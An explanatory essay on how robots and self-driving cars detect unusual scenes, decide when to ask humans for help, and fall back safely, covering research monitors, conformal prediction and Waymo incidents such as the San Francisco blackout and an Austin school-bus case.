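A scene can mislead a self-driving car even when every object in it is familiar. Tesla drivers have met a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights, which the car's display showed as a stream of real ones. They have also met billboards with pictures of stop signs, which made cars brake. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such scenes semantic anomalies. In the lorry example, the car correctly detects a traffic light but wrongly treats it as one that controls the road.

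They recreated these cases in the CARLA simulator, along with oddities such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, an object detector listed what was in view, and an early OpenAI language model judged whether anything on the list could confuse the car. The researchers compared this monitor with two conventional ones on 50 anomalies:

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms on ordinary observations |
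|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Distance in feature space | 48% | 21% |
| Uncertainty of the object detector | 30% | 7% |

At two observations a second, a false alarm rate of 22% means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. Mistakes in the object list caused most of these. With a perfect list, the language model caught every anomaly and raised false alarms on 8% of ordinary observations, which is still about one every six seconds.

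The scoring also favours the monitors. A single alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as a catch, but false alarms were counted separately for each observation. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten observations (1 − 0.78¹⁰). The distance monitor had the same advantage and almost the same false alarm rate, yet caught only about half of the anomalies, so the scoring probably does not explain the language model's lead.

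When the object detector made a mistake, the language model raised an alarm in only 9% of cases, because it relies on the detector's list and can't detect errors in it. The monitor based on the detector's uncertainty caught 80% of these mistakes, although with a looser threshold that produced false alarms 46% of the time. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

A system that spots odd scenes can also still miss failures. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put blocks into bowls while a misleading object lay nearby, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of these objects. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even without a misleading object, and it sometimes reached repeatedly for empty space, which can't be predicted from a description of the table.

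### Monitoring the policy instead of the scene

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the internal state of a vision-language-action model (VLA) while the robot works. When a VLA starts to fail, its feature vectors tend to move into the same region whatever the task. The researchers trained a small network g to recognise this from recordings of successful and failed attempts, and added up its output over time:

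s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), for τ from 1 to t

Here e_τ is the VLA's feature vector at time τ, and σ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1. People had to label only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect monitor 100%. The monitor averaged 78.0% on simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 73.9% for the best distance measure. In the two set-ups where the researchers could calculate the VLA's own confidence, the best version of it reached 61.6%, while the monitor averaged 77.0% there.

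A monitor like this could stop some failures, but it still ranks more than one pair in five in the wrong order. Some alarms also come late. In tests on a real arm, for example, one alarm came after the robot had frozen and another after an object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm that late is still useful if the robot has dropped a towel, which it can pick up again, but it can't prevent the damage if the object is a wine glass.

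False alarms matter more when danger is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous scenes and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary ones, and one scene in 1,000 is dangerous. In 1,000 scenes, it will raise on average about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, and a car can't pull over for every alarm.

### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

One solution is to use a fast monitor to flag unusual scenes and a more capable model to assess whether they matter. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for a delivery drone. The monitor compares a description of the scene with earlier ones, using a small language model that takes about 28 milliseconds. If the scene is unusual, a large language model assesses whether the drone should continue or go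 to a fallback site, such as an open field.

In a text-only test, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. But it took about 19 seconds to answer when the researchers queried it from the drone's onboard computer. By then, a fast-moving machine may no longer be able to reach the fallback site.

The drone's planner therefore keeps its options open. It continually calculates a path to the goal and a path to each fallback site. All the fallback paths must use the same commands for the first K time steps:

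u_i(t) = u_j(t), for t = 0, …, K − 1 and all fallbacks i and j

K is the longest time the large model may take. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the paths while it waits, so every site is still within reach when the answer arrives. This usually slows the drone down.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay did so 23% of the time, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger did so 15% of the time. Reaching the site doesn't mean that the model chose the right one. The simulation assumed that an answer takes at most 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time, but would travel about 260 metres if the answer took 19 seconds. Newer models may answer faster. Even then, a car on a narrow bridge may have no fallback to keep available.

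### When should a robot ask?

A robot needs to ask for help when it might otherwise make a mistake, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, but it is useless if it asks about everything. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that lets the user choose an acceptable error rate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

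Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

To find out how far to trust these probabilities, the researchers first collect N calibration cases in which a person has marked the right option. Each case gets the score

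κ = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right option)

so a high score means the model did badly. For an error rate ε, the threshold q is the score in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

when the scores run from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score.

If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. When the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. When the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.90, it is the only option left, and the robot goes ahead.

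The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. There is therefore a 90% chance that its score is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, in which case the set contains the right option. This holds however bad the model's probabilities are.

The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, so the rate with any one set could be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold to be 99% confident of meeting the target with their own set.

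In a test in an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo received deliberately ambiguous instructions, with a target of choosing an acceptable plan in 85% of trials. It did so in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed only 76% of the tasks, but the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not whether the arm can carry it out.

The robot asked for help in 67% of those trials. A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities had to ask in 81% to choose equally well. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list whatever they were, KnowNo still met the target but had to ask in 86%. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that a robot understands much, because a robot that understood nothing could satisfy it by asking every time.

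### Why the guarantee fails when it is most needed

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which isn't true under distribution shift. Engineers might calibrate a robot in ordinary kitchens and then send it to a family whose allergic child has a separate chopping board. If the robot assigns a probability of 95% to using the nearest clean board, only that option remains in the set, so the robot doesn't ask, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. If the right option falls below the threshold in 25% of this family's cases, the robot's error rate is 25% instead of the guaranteed 10%.

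Sinha and colleagues measured a similar breakdown in simulated driving. They set a distance monitor's threshold so that about 5% of ordinary scenes would trigger it. When they calibrated it only on routes that never passed the anomalous objects, false alarms on ordinary scenes rose to 57%, because the monitor was reacting to unfamiliar scenery that didn't affect the driving. The shift made the monitor too cautious, unlike the robot with the chopping board, which was too bold.

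*SAFE* also sets its threshold by conformal prediction, but its guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures. If new attempts resemble the calibration attempts, at most a chosen share of the successful ones will trigger the monitor.

Engineers can recalibrate in each new place. Ren and colleagues suggest that a household robot could collect cases with its owner, and labelling 400 cases took them between 1.5 and 4 hours. That might be acceptable in a kitchen, but it doesn't work for rare and dangerous events. The position formula gives a usable threshold only if

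N ≥ 1/ε − 1

An error rate of 10% requires at least nine cases, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999, all from conditions like those the machine will meet. With fewer cases, the set has to include every option, so the robot must always ask.

### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down is often the best first response, because it gives the machine more time and makes a collision less severe. It isn't always enough. In San Antonio, a Waymo slowed down but still drove into floodwater. On a freeway, slowing down also creates a new danger, because a car doing 30 mph is an obstacle to traffic moving at 65 mph.

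Stopping has the same problem, but worse. In simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, every misleading sign or strange object tested made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of a junction or a freeway. A two-legged robot that switches off its motors falls over, and one that freezes while holding a hot pan may be more dangerous than one that puts the pan down.

The right place to stop depends on what has happened. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, it stopped almost immediately in its lane, according to the NTSB. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Staying put was sensible, because a car that moves after hitting someone may drag them, as the Cruise robotaxi did in 2023. But a car that stops in its lane because a traffic light is out may block a fire engine. To decide whether to stay in its lane or move, a car needs some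 information about the cause of its uncertainty.

### A blackout and a queue

The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure what to do. Waymo's "fleet response" workers answer questions from its cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Unlike NEO's operators, they only give the car information or advice.

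On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they also sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment. Requests arrived faster than workers could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion.

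*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, repeats figures that Waymo had disclosed. The 829 Waymo cars in the area stopped 1,593 times for more than two minutes, and in 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, officials heard at a city hearing in March that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

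One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Two others got in the way of fire crews, including the crew sent to the burning substation that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city warns that its records weren't designed to measure the cars' effect, which is hard to separate from that of the blackout.

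When cars request remote help more often, long delays can follow. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and its remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car requests help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. If each moving car requests help every 20 minutes, 40 requests arrive per minute, twice what the workers can handle. The queue then grows until only 400 cars are still moving, because those 400 produce exactly 20 requests a minute. The other 400 wait in the street for about 20 minutes each.

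These numbers are invented because, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote workers to cars. They illustrate why a service that works on ordinary days can fail suddenly. Staffing is usually based on cars needing help at different times, but a blackout makes many of them uncertain at once, much as one set of cones can mislead several cars that run the same software.

The stopped cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, points out that workers may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate problem. Firefighters sometimes had to move the cars themselves. SFMTA says firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can give them control.

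Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since the cars could cross dark junctions and the company hadn't planned for so many questions. But the software determined when a car should ask, and in response Waymo began updating it with information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also promised better emergency procedures.

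This is a sensible correction for power cuts, because a dark traffic light is no longer puzzling during a known blackout. It might not help after an earthquake, when lights, roads and phone networks might all fail together. San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans with local agencies.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

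KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person who helps the robot answers correctly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which a human helper did not. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

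The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB hadn't yet determined the probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

The incident happened about two months after Waymo installed its school-bus recall update, but it doesn't match the fault in the recall report. This time the car stopped and sent a question about the right issue. It might have kept waiting without the worker's answer.

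A car could treat a person's answer as evidence instead of as an instruction. Suppose its cameras suggest a 90% chance that the signals are active, and workers give the wrong answer 5% of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. After a "No", they become

9 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47

which is a probability of about 32%. That is far too high to drive past children, when the cost of waiting is perhaps a minute. The published account doesn't give the car's own estimate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this rule would have kept it there.

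Waymo could also require a second worker to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If two workers each made mistakes 5% of the time, independently, both would be wrong in only one case in 400. But if the camera image is poor or the question is confusing, they may well make the same mistake. Asking a second worker would also make the queue longer during a blackout.
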